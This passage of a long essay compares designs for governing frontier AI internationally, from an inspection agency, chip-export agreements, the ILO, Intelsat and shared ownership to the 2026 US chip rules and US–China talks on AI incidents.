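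The agency could start small. The nuclear agency's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. In 2023, Trager and colleagues published a rival design, which would certify whether each state supervises its developers properly and leave the inspection of companies to the states. Belfield thinks the members of his proposed agency would most likely be American allies, without China. It could then restrain its members' developers but not assure them that Chinese developers were being equally careful.

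States also need a reason to let inspectors in, so Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept the atomic agency's safeguards. Parties would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the AI agency had found compliant. The companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of members would be enough. Companies would have to report their sales, and a basic register would need reports from only six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Chips go out of date so quickly that a country could not stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

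Belfield concedes that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. The nuclear treaty at least obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament, but the chip agreement puts no comparable duty on the states that make the chips. The agreement also depends on those states continuing to value control more than sales. Belfield expected the American export controls to last because both parties supported them. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

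CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model because particle accelerators, like frontier AI, became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and companies are mainly suppliers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025 when she presented plans for large European computing centres that scientists and companies could use.

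Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN fails for frontier models because they have military uses and spies would try to steal them. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A laboratory that published the weights of a model able to attack power grids would give others that ability. CERN's approach is much better suited to research on testing and controlling AI systems, where openness does less harm.

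Belfield prefers that frontier models be built by a partnership of the United States, democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. His example is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and received access according to what they paid. In Belfield's partnership, companies would also contribute money, chips and expertise and share in the profits, much as telecommunications operators did in the satellite organisation Intelsat.

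Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by simple majority and by votes weighted according to contributions. He expects none of these, because the American government would not accept deadlock or being outvoted. It would make the decisions, and allies and companies could object or leave. The threat to leave would give them some influence, since the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. He ranks the partnership above a private or purely American project for legitimacy, which is plausible. But Kenyans would have no government in the partnership, and Dutch voters would have one that could leave but could not outvote other members.

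All these designs let somebody keep training frontier models. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, published a draft agreement to halt this training until it can be done safely. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at practically every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 computing operations, track advanced chips and ban some kinds of research. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Belfield's figure, or about twenty times the limit.

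People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to give up the work that now defines them and would have no seat. The drafters acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. The draft also makes the later decision about when it is safe to resume extremely important. If the leading states made that decision alone, people elsewhere would have as little say as they do now.

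### How companies vote in the International Labour Organization

None of the five proposals gives companies a vote on the rules, but the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives employers one. Under the ILO constitution, every member country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so the employers' delegate can vote against the government's delegates from the same country. The government nominates the employers' and workers' delegates, but must do so in agreement with the organisations that best represent employers and workers.

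The conference adopts a convention by two thirds of the votes cast. Suppose 180 countries send full delegations and all 720 delegates vote. Adoption then takes 480 votes, so opponents need 241 to prevent it. The 180 employers hold a quarter of the votes and are 61 short. If every worker votes in favour, those 61 must come from the 360 government delegates, which is just over one sixth of them. With n countries, more than 4n/3 votes must be against, and the employers have n, so the share of the 2n government delegates they need is more than

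(4n/3 − n) / 2n = 1/6.

Governments and workers together can therefore overrule the employers. Governments alone cannot adopt anything, because their 360 votes are 120 short.

The workers' votes are essential to this balance. Suppose an AI body copied the voting rule without them, and each country sent two government delegates and one company delegate. Adopting a rule would take 360 of the 540 votes, and companies would hold 180. If the companies all voted against a rule, they would need only one government delegate to join them to block it.

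Opponents can also defeat a convention by not voting, because a vote is void if fewer than half of the delegates attending the conference vote for or against. A convention on work in fishing failed this way in 2005, although a committee had approved it without needing a vote. The employers and many Asian governments abstained, according to ICSF (2021), an organisation that supports fishworkers.

Brightmine's *ILO Conference debates global employment issues* gives the result as 288 in favour, 8 against and 139 abstentions. The 296 votes for and against were one short of the quorum of 297 reported in ICSF's *Work In Fishing*. If one abstainer had voted against the convention, it would have passed by 288 to 9. Brightmine attributes the failure to a missed two-thirds majority, but its threshold of 290 votes counts the abstainers as voters. Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing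 Sector* reports that the conference adopted a fishing convention in 2007 by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions.

The organisation has also begun to regulate software. On 12 June 2026 it adopted a convention on platform work, which covers the algorithms used to manage gig workers. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Employers' delegates hold a quarter of the votes, so they clearly did not oppose the convention as a group.

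Even so, a country does not have to apply a convention just because the conference adopted it. Every member must put the convention before its legislature or another competent authority, normally within a year, even if all its delegates voted against it. If that authority refuses, the government must report from time to time on its law and on what prevents ratification.

In an AI version of the ILO, the government seats would be easy to fill, but the company seat would be harder because most countries have no frontier developer. In Kenya it might go to banks and telephone companies that build services on foreign models, and they could well vote for strict duties on their suppliers. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to share one delegate, perhaps with their business customers. Developers would be a small minority, which would limit their power. To avoid wasting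 their knowledge, they could serve as non-voting advisers, whom ILO delegates are allowed to bring.

It is least clear who should replace the workers. Unions could represent translators who lose work and people who label training data, but not the patients of a hospital that criminals attack. Many countries have patient groups and consumer associations, but few of these can claim to represent people the way a union with a million paying members can. A government might also pick whichever group was least likely to disagree with it. The ILO conference can vote by a two-thirds majority to refuse a delegate whom a government has nominated improperly.

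The constitution also has a rule against one-sided delegations. If a country sends an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer may sit and speak but not vote. An AI body could apply this rule to developers from the start, letting them speak but giving them a vote only if the people their models put at risk had delegates of their own.

### What exists in late 2026

A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created two United Nations AI bodies, neither of which makes binding decisions. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, so a developer's employee can be a member but cannot represent the company. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against. The panel summarises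 existing research in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel has no power to make a developer share its test results.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. The Dialogue's task is "to discuss international cooperation" and share good practice, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

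Technology companies took part in the dialogue, as FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) notes. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the organisers had invited stakeholders as well as governments to offer to co-chair thematic discussions. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours of the first plenary debate and other participants one hour. The dialogue resulted in a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia.

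Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other forums for cooperation are shrinking. It includes many governments that belong to none of the main AI initiatives, but its influence is less clear. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep control of AI diplomacy even where companies and campaigners take part, because states set the agenda, negotiate and carry out the results. Those results are mostly non-binding, and the companies, which attend only as participants, still decide what to release.

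National AI institutes know more about the models. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, bringing together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The members compare testing methods and run joint tests.

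Developers are not members of the network, but the institutes depend on them for access to unreleased models, mostly under voluntary agreements. The European AI Office can demand information, but its power to do so comes from the AI Act, not the network. The network cannot stop a release or order a member to act. Belfield hopes that once the institutes agree on how to test for a danger and their governments put the method into national law, it will become a common standard that an inspection agency could later enforce. The technical work is already under way, but only governments can take the legal steps.

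### Despotism, self-government and capture

John Rawls, among others, feared that a world state would easily become despotic because no rival power would be left to end its rule. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, replies that global governance need not mean a world government or copy the structure of a nation state. None of the five proposals is a world government, but a body with a narrow purpose can still have great power. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regular signal from an outside party. If one authority sent all the signals, it could disable a country's hospitals along with its laboratories.

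He also describes a safeguard against a despot, in which chips begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it. This gives each party a veto, which creates a risk of deadlock. A designer could limit the veto to the largest training runs and let ordinary uses continue without permission.

Another objection is that an institution that can overrule a parliament takes power away from the people who elected that parliament. Cosmopolitans answer that global democracy would give people more control, because they could influence decisions that others now take for them. This is convincing for Kenyans, who have hardly any influence over frontier developers to lose, but less so for Americans, whose government would have to share its power.

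Coeckelbergh answers the objection that states will never give up sovereignty by pointing to aviation and nuclear technology, where they have accepted common rules. The leading powers had strong reasons to agree to these rules. Their airlines needed to land abroad, and they did not want more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI institution has to offer its most powerful member something of similar value.

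Capture means that companies steer their regulator for their own benefit. Coeckelbergh warns that large technology companies may monopolise the regulation of AI as well as its development. He is particularly uneasy about people like Altman, who in his view help create the problem and then claim to sell the solution. The risk of capture is greater in AI than in most industries, because regulators need the companies' knowledge and access to their models, and may hope to work for the companies later.

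Excluding companies from negotiations does not prevent this. In the 1990s, governments negotiated about inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The American pharmaceutical industry had no seat at the talks, but Belfield recalls that it lobbied against the plan for fear of losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

Giving companies a formal role in decisions has its own dangers. In 2012 employer representatives at the ILO disputed its legal experts' view that a convention protects the right to strike. They refused to agree on a list of countries whose violations a conference committee should examine, and the committee examined none that year.

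Giving companies a seat without a vote avoids that kind of obstruction and still puts their arguments on record, where others can answer them. The institution should also publish what companies submit, employ its own testers, and bar its officials from joining a developer for some years after they leave. A developer could still persuade its home government to vote on its behalf.

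## Tying members together through economic stakes

States can also influence an AI developer without sharing an institution with it. They can buy part of the company, claim a share of its profits, or control something it needs, such as chips. A member that breaks the terms of such an economic community risks losing money or supplies.

Many of these economic ties already exist. A Californian developer may use chips from Taiwan, rent a data centre in Abu Dhabi and sell to customers in a hundred countries. Economic cosmopolitans in the strict sense would change little beyond lowering tariffs.

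### One world market and its critics

In the eighteenth century, many European governments restricted imports to keep money at home. Adam Smith argued for freer trade, and Hegewisch turned the argument into the ideal of a single world market. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hegewisch reasoned that a nation gains by importing goods that cost more to produce at home than to buy abroad. The nations that sell to it grow richer and can then buy more from it. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman defended open markets in the twentieth century.

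Suppose Kenya could train its own AI model for $500 million or rent a better one from an American developer for $20 million a year. Hegewisch would tell it to rent, since renting would take 25 years to cost as much. But that advice holds only if the seller keeps selling. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and a country that had given up its own laboratory would have had no model of its own to use instead. Smith recognised this limit and supported laws that reserved much of England's trade for English ships, because he thought defence mattered more than wealth.

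Critics of the single market worry about inequality. If governments shrink as Hegewisch expected, nobody may be left to help people the market makes poor. A translator in Nairobi who loses her work to an AI model may have to retrain or move abroad, away from her family and language, and nothing guarantees her a job that pays enough to live on. Marx and Engels went further and argued that talk of free trade and mutual benefit served to justify the misery of workers.

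Critics complain that multinationals can dictate terms to weak states, and the same complaint applies to AI developers. A developer could demand cheap electricity, tax relief and hospital records from a government that depends on it, whatever the voters want.

Even a free market depends on political decisions. In 1939 Hayek argued for a federation of states whose common market would make it hard for any member to protect its own industries. The economic proposals for AI need many more political decisions, including who may own a developer, which government taxes its profits, and who gets chips when they are scarce. These proposals use markets to exercise political control, which Hegewisch hoped markets would make mostly unnecessary.

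### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. The telephone company AT&T was planning one, but most international calls ran between America and Europe, so it had little reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted influence in those countries, and in 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a worldwide system with other nations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the resulting consortium.

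Two agreements set up Intelsat in 1964. Governments signed the first, which set its purpose and voting rules. The second covered money and operations, and each government either signed it or designated a telecommunications body to do so. COMSAT signed for the United States and the Post Office for Britain. These bodies contributed capital and paid for the channels they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the income and free access to the technical information. A similar pair of agreements for AI would let a developer take on duties and earn returns under the operating agreement without becoming a party to the agreement between governments.

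Each member's votes and investment depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its telephone traffic. Forethought puts the original American share at 60.1 per cent, but the agreement lists 61, and only that figure fits the other rules. Members who joined later could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes combined, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to 0.83 × 61 = 50.6 per cent, still a majority, whereas a starting share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9.

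Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a majority plus the consent of partners with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members could not agree within 60 days on matters such as the budget or a launch, the additional share required fell to 8.5 per cent, which allowed the three to end the deadlock. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

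The Americans had accepted from the start that they would have to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes at 40 per cent, however much it used the system. The other governors on the board divided the votes above the cap equally. Suppose a consortium has four members who invest as follows:

| Member | Share of investment (%) | Votes without the cap (%) | Votes with the cap (%) |
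|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 61 | 40 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 16 |

Under the cap, member A gives up 21 percentage points of the vote, and each of the others gains 7. A could win any simple-majority vote alone without the cap, but with it A needs a partner, and the other three can outvote it by 60 to 40. When a decision takes two thirds of the votes, any one partner is enough for A without the cap, but with it A needs two, because even B would bring it only to 65 per cent. A can still block any such decision, since the others have only 60 per cent between them, and it still collects 61 per cent of the returns.

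A further rule weakened this veto on Intelsat's real board, which could take an important decision if all but three of its governors agreed, regardless of how much each had invested. Intelsat also had an assembly in which every state had one vote, but the board ran the business.

Poor countries gained a service that AT&T would probably not have offered them, and by 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent. But the United States had kept these countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. When they joined, they had few votes because they made few international calls.

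The consortium lasted as long as its richer members needed it. National satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat could not charge some countries more than others, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it had to cut them in poor countries too. The rich members no longer wanted to pay for this, and the end of the Cold War removed the American motive. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, went bankrupt in 2020 and now belongs to SES, a satellite operator in Luxembourg. A small intergovernmental body still checks that poor countries keep their connections.

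### Whether the same design would work for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to consider using Intelsat's design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They argue that Intelsat shows a leading country can gain by sharing a valuable technology. Intelsat was also quick to set up. The first agreements came only two years after the American statute, because the United States negotiated with a few allies and left the hardest questions for later. America's allies would have more bargaining power now than in 1964, since AI developers depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines.

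The paper concedes that AGI would have far more military value than satellites, and that private companies, not governments, now lead the field. To address the military problem, it proposes limiting membership, perhaps to the five English-speaking countries that share intelligence, with a second tier for others. A smaller membership would make the project easier to agree on but leave most of humanity with a limited role or none.

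In a more serious objection, a commenter on the forum version, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, suspects that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Unlike an Intelsat member, which could not take the satellites when it left, a member of an AI consortium could leave with a copy of the model's weights, so the threat of exclusion would mean little. To prevent this, members would have to use the model on machines that the consortium controls, which brings back the question of who controls the consortium.

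MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks that most of the benefits depend on the project having a monopoly on developing AGI and keeping the leading country from sliding into a dictatorship. Intelsat met neither condition, and did not need to. The Soviet Union started a rival system in 1971 without endangering anyone. In his forum post *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) calls the proposal closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

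### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host country could still block a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise a developer, impose special taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for each country.

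Bostrom prefers letting foreigners invest in an AI developer to creating a new treaty organisation, because property law and stock exchanges already exist, while a treaty could take years. Foreign investors would also have less reason to race against the developer or sabotage it. The plan needs little government money, and existing developers are more likely to accept it than a takeover.

He defends its fairness by comparing it with a project that the American government owns. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has practically everything. If a fraction p of the population shares something equally and the rest have none of it, the coefficient is

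G = 1 − p.

Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so even if they all had an equal stake in the national project, its global Gini coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92.

The comparison favours Bostrom's plan, but a family in rural Malawi with no savings would own nothing in either case. Bostrom replies that such people would have even less influence over a national project, and that governments, charities or churches could buy shares on their behalf, though someone would have to fund those purchases. He also concedes that the host country would collect most of the tax on the developer's profits, so other governments might do better under an arrangement like Intelsat.

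Buying shares does not necessarily give an investor much power. As an illustration, Bostrom imagines three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Everyone could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, and founders could receive shares with 1,000 votes. If 99 of every 100 shares have one vote and the other has 1,000, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent. Investors around the world could then own nearly the whole company and still be unable to delay a release. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but founders have no reason to sell voting control if they want to keep it.

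Even investors who have votes may not use them to restrain a developer. Bostrom expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to protect a developer from confiscation because they have money in it. For the same reason, they may oppose a safety rule that delays its most profitable model. He hopes they will also consider how AGI affects the rest of their lives. An investor who owns shares in hospitals and power companies loses money if an AI model damages them, but people without shares face the same danger and have no vote.

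Bostrom also describes a way for foreign countries to enforce their rights. The developer's data centres would keep running only while enough countries sent a regular coded signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six would have to withhold theirs to shut down the machines. He intends this powerful sanction to protect investors if the American government seizes the company, not to protect the public from the company.

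### Pledging extreme profits

People who own no shares could still receive some of AI developers' profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that developers promise in advance to give away part of any profits beyond what any company has ever earned. The clause measures profits as a share of world economic output.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion. A clause might take nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of that, or $120 billion, then 1 per cent of profits up to $1.2 trillion, and 20 per cent of anything above. A developer that earned $2 trillion in a year would owe

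0.01 × $1,080 billion + 0.20 × $800 billion = $170.8 billion,

which is about $21 for every person alive. A developer that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the first developer would also owe its home state up to $420 billion, more than twice as much as it gave the rest of the world.

The promise has a low expected cost while such profits seem unlikely, which is why O'Keefe and his colleagues wanted developers to sign early. A developer that earned $2 trillion would owe much more, and could hire excellent lawyers to argue that the money belonged to a subsidiary outside the clause. Somebody therefore needs the right to sue, for instance an independent trust that receives the money and can inspect the accounts.

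Although a trust whose income rises with an AI developer's profits could make the developer pay, it could not make the developer careful. The trust might even come to oppose a pause in AI development, because lower profits would reduce its income. A hospital that lost its records because of the developer's model would also have no special claim on the trust's money.

OpenAI's cap on profits worked in a similar way. It limited the earliest investors, in 2019, to returns of 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about 26 per cent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could negotiate conditions on the change because they supervise charities. People outside those states had no standing to object, although the non-profit's stated beneficiary was humanity.

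### What sovereign funds own

Some governments already invest in frontier developers through sovereign funds, which manage a state's savings. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, bought into OpenAI in 2024. Qatar's fund joined an Anthropic funding round in 2025. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX also took part. The sizes of most of these stakes are not public. Norway's fund owns slightly more than 1 per cent of several listed technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

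These investments benefit the citizens of states that have oil money or large reserves. A government that borrows to pay its teachers has no money to invest, even though the models may endanger its hospitals as much as Norway's.

The funds have little formal power over the developers. Alphabet's two founders together hold a majority of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, so Norway can vote against them but cannot outvote them. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of the directors. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes. GIC's investment did not help Singaporeans when Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's models four months later.

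An investor has more influence over a developer that needs another few billion dollars from it. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators. He wanted investment that gave the investors no control, but warned that the hope of further funding could still give them some soft power. Investors could use such influence to demand more safety, or to demand earlier access to a model and fewer questions about how they use it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors pressed for his return.

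A fund can also come to depend on the companies it invests in. Norway's fund has long excluded companies for serious ethical violations. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies. Those shares help pay for Norwegian pensions and schools, so selling them for ethical reasons would be expensive.

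### Supply clubs

A government that controls a developer's supplies has more power over it than most shareholders do. In December 2025 the United States and a few allies founded Pax Silica, a group to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI requires. An American official said in The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* that members would have "reliable access to the inputs and infrastructure" they need to compete.

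The group went further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States signed it with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports list only nine governments in all, including NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, which relies on the *Financial Times* and leaves out Singapore. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later.

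The signatories pledge to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* explains that this covers software and knowledge as well as goods. The declaration also covers the ports, networks and power supplies that the industry depends on. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that it creates five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* adds that the members plan a joint list of technologies to protect.

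Members owe these duties to each other. The founding declaration of Pax Silica, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, promises prosperity and security "for our peoples". A secure chip supply may benefit people elsewhere, but the members' duties resemble engineers' duty to protect each other's fees more than their duty to warn tenants.

On 16 November, a day after the signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule that shows how exclusion works in practice. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that American law already required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, and to any buyer in about 40 countries. But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence if a supplier knows a data centre will give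 such a company access to more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies based in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them perform 3 × 10^17. At that rate, training GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations, would take just over two years. The threshold lets a Chinese university or hospital rent enough chips for ordinary work, but doesn't let a developer rent enough to train a frontier model. If a developer rents chips below the threshold in several data centres that share the work, the rule counts those data centres together.

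Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also covers chips that a data centre has already installed, if it later rents them to a restricted customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or the US government may stop their future supplies. It can also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

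A data centre operator that wants next year's chips has a good reason to check its customers, so no Malaysian court has to enforce any of this. Exclusion is therefore faster than a lawsuit, and the excluding government doesn't have to prove its case to anyone first. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale questions whether the department has the authority to regulate remote computing. The department's order against Anthropic's models had the same weakness.

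Membership of the club gave little protection from the rule. It requires licences for chips going to Singapore, which had signed the declaration the day before, on the grounds that chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also sets a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, and disrupts Israeli chip designers that do not yet have approval. All three governments had agreed to protect the supply chain together, but the member that controlled the most important supplies set the rule alone.

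The rule excludes companies based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, regardless of how they behave. The embargoed countries include Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China. The department will consider licences case by case, but a Chinese developer has no clear way to earn access by testing its models more carefully. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would at least give states a reason to adopt safety standards, since they could buy chips once they complied.

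Exclusion also loses much of its force once a government has used it. A developer that has lost access to American chips has little more to lose by ignoring American wishes, and a strong reason to help Chinese manufacturers develop substitutes. China can also retaliate. By Hindustan Times' figures, it processes 90 per cent of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need, and makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets. It has suspended its export controls on some of these materials only until 10 January 2027. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new American rule is already straining the two countries' truce.

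When the San Francisco Declaration appeared, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. If each side now builds its own supply chain, it will be less vulnerable to the other's threats but also freer to ignore the other's rules. This split could do more harm than the separate Soviet satellite network, which stayed small and harmed nobody, because an AI model trained in one bloc could shut down hospitals in the other.

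## Including rival powers and countries without frontier developers

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models, so a rule that only one country follows leaves everybody exposed to the other's models. Most governments have no frontier developer and usually join arrangements that others have written, if they join any. The founders of a community therefore have to choose between starting with the few states that can agree and waiting for all the states it is meant to serve.

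### A small club or a universal body

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They had to satisfy only three governments, which had carried out nearly all nuclear tests until then. But France and China stayed out of the treaty. China exploded its first bomb above ground the following year and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

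A small club can agree quickly on something substantial, but outsiders can undercut it. The danger is greater in AI than it was in nuclear testing, because a developer outside the club can also take the customers that members turn away. An early sign of failure would be members citing an outsider's newest model as a reason to relax their rule.

A universal body has no outsiders and can claim to speak for everyone, but it finds agreement much harder. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a strict rule, independently of the others. The chance that all n states accept it is

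0.95ⁿ,

which is about 60 per cent for 10 states and about one in 700 for 128. Real governments influence each other, and negotiators rarely let a text fail. They weaken it until nobody objects.

Something like this seems to have happened with autonomous weapons. OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a non-binding framework in 2026, after more than a decade of negotiations in Geneva, and that human rights groups complained it weakened the protection of civilians. An AI system wrote this summary, so the details need checking against the document itself.

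Governments can reach agreement more easily if they limit what they try to agree on. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) recommends cooperation in separate fields, such as cybersecurity, health care and environmental monitoring, instead of a comprehensive agreement on principles. Two rivals can share flood warnings, for example, without agreeing on what a person is owed. However, they will tend to choose fields in which neither gives up much, so this approach is unlikely to produce a limit on the next frontier model.

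A small group could also negotiate first and let others join later. GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, points out that the Council of Europe can set standards well beyond Europe because its conventions are open to non-member states. Kenya, for example, could sign the AI convention, but on terms that other governments wrote.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The smallest club that could restrain most frontier developers would consist of the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the following week China's foreign ministry confirmed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" at the summit, but Washington presented the outcome as a list of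 deals while Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

The talks became more specific in September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Beijing confirmed that the two men had discussed AI but did not comment on the proposal, according to Gândul's Romanian report *SUA și China pregătesc o „linie directă” pentru gestionarea crizelor*. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

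The two September texts are similar in substance. Both provide for a "bilateral communication channel" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and maintained that both leaders had agreed to that name, while the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI. Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

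Bessent explained his aims in November, before the leaders met again. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. Yet nobody had announced who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

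Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the American government had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. In a television interview the next day, Bessent announced the best-known result, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

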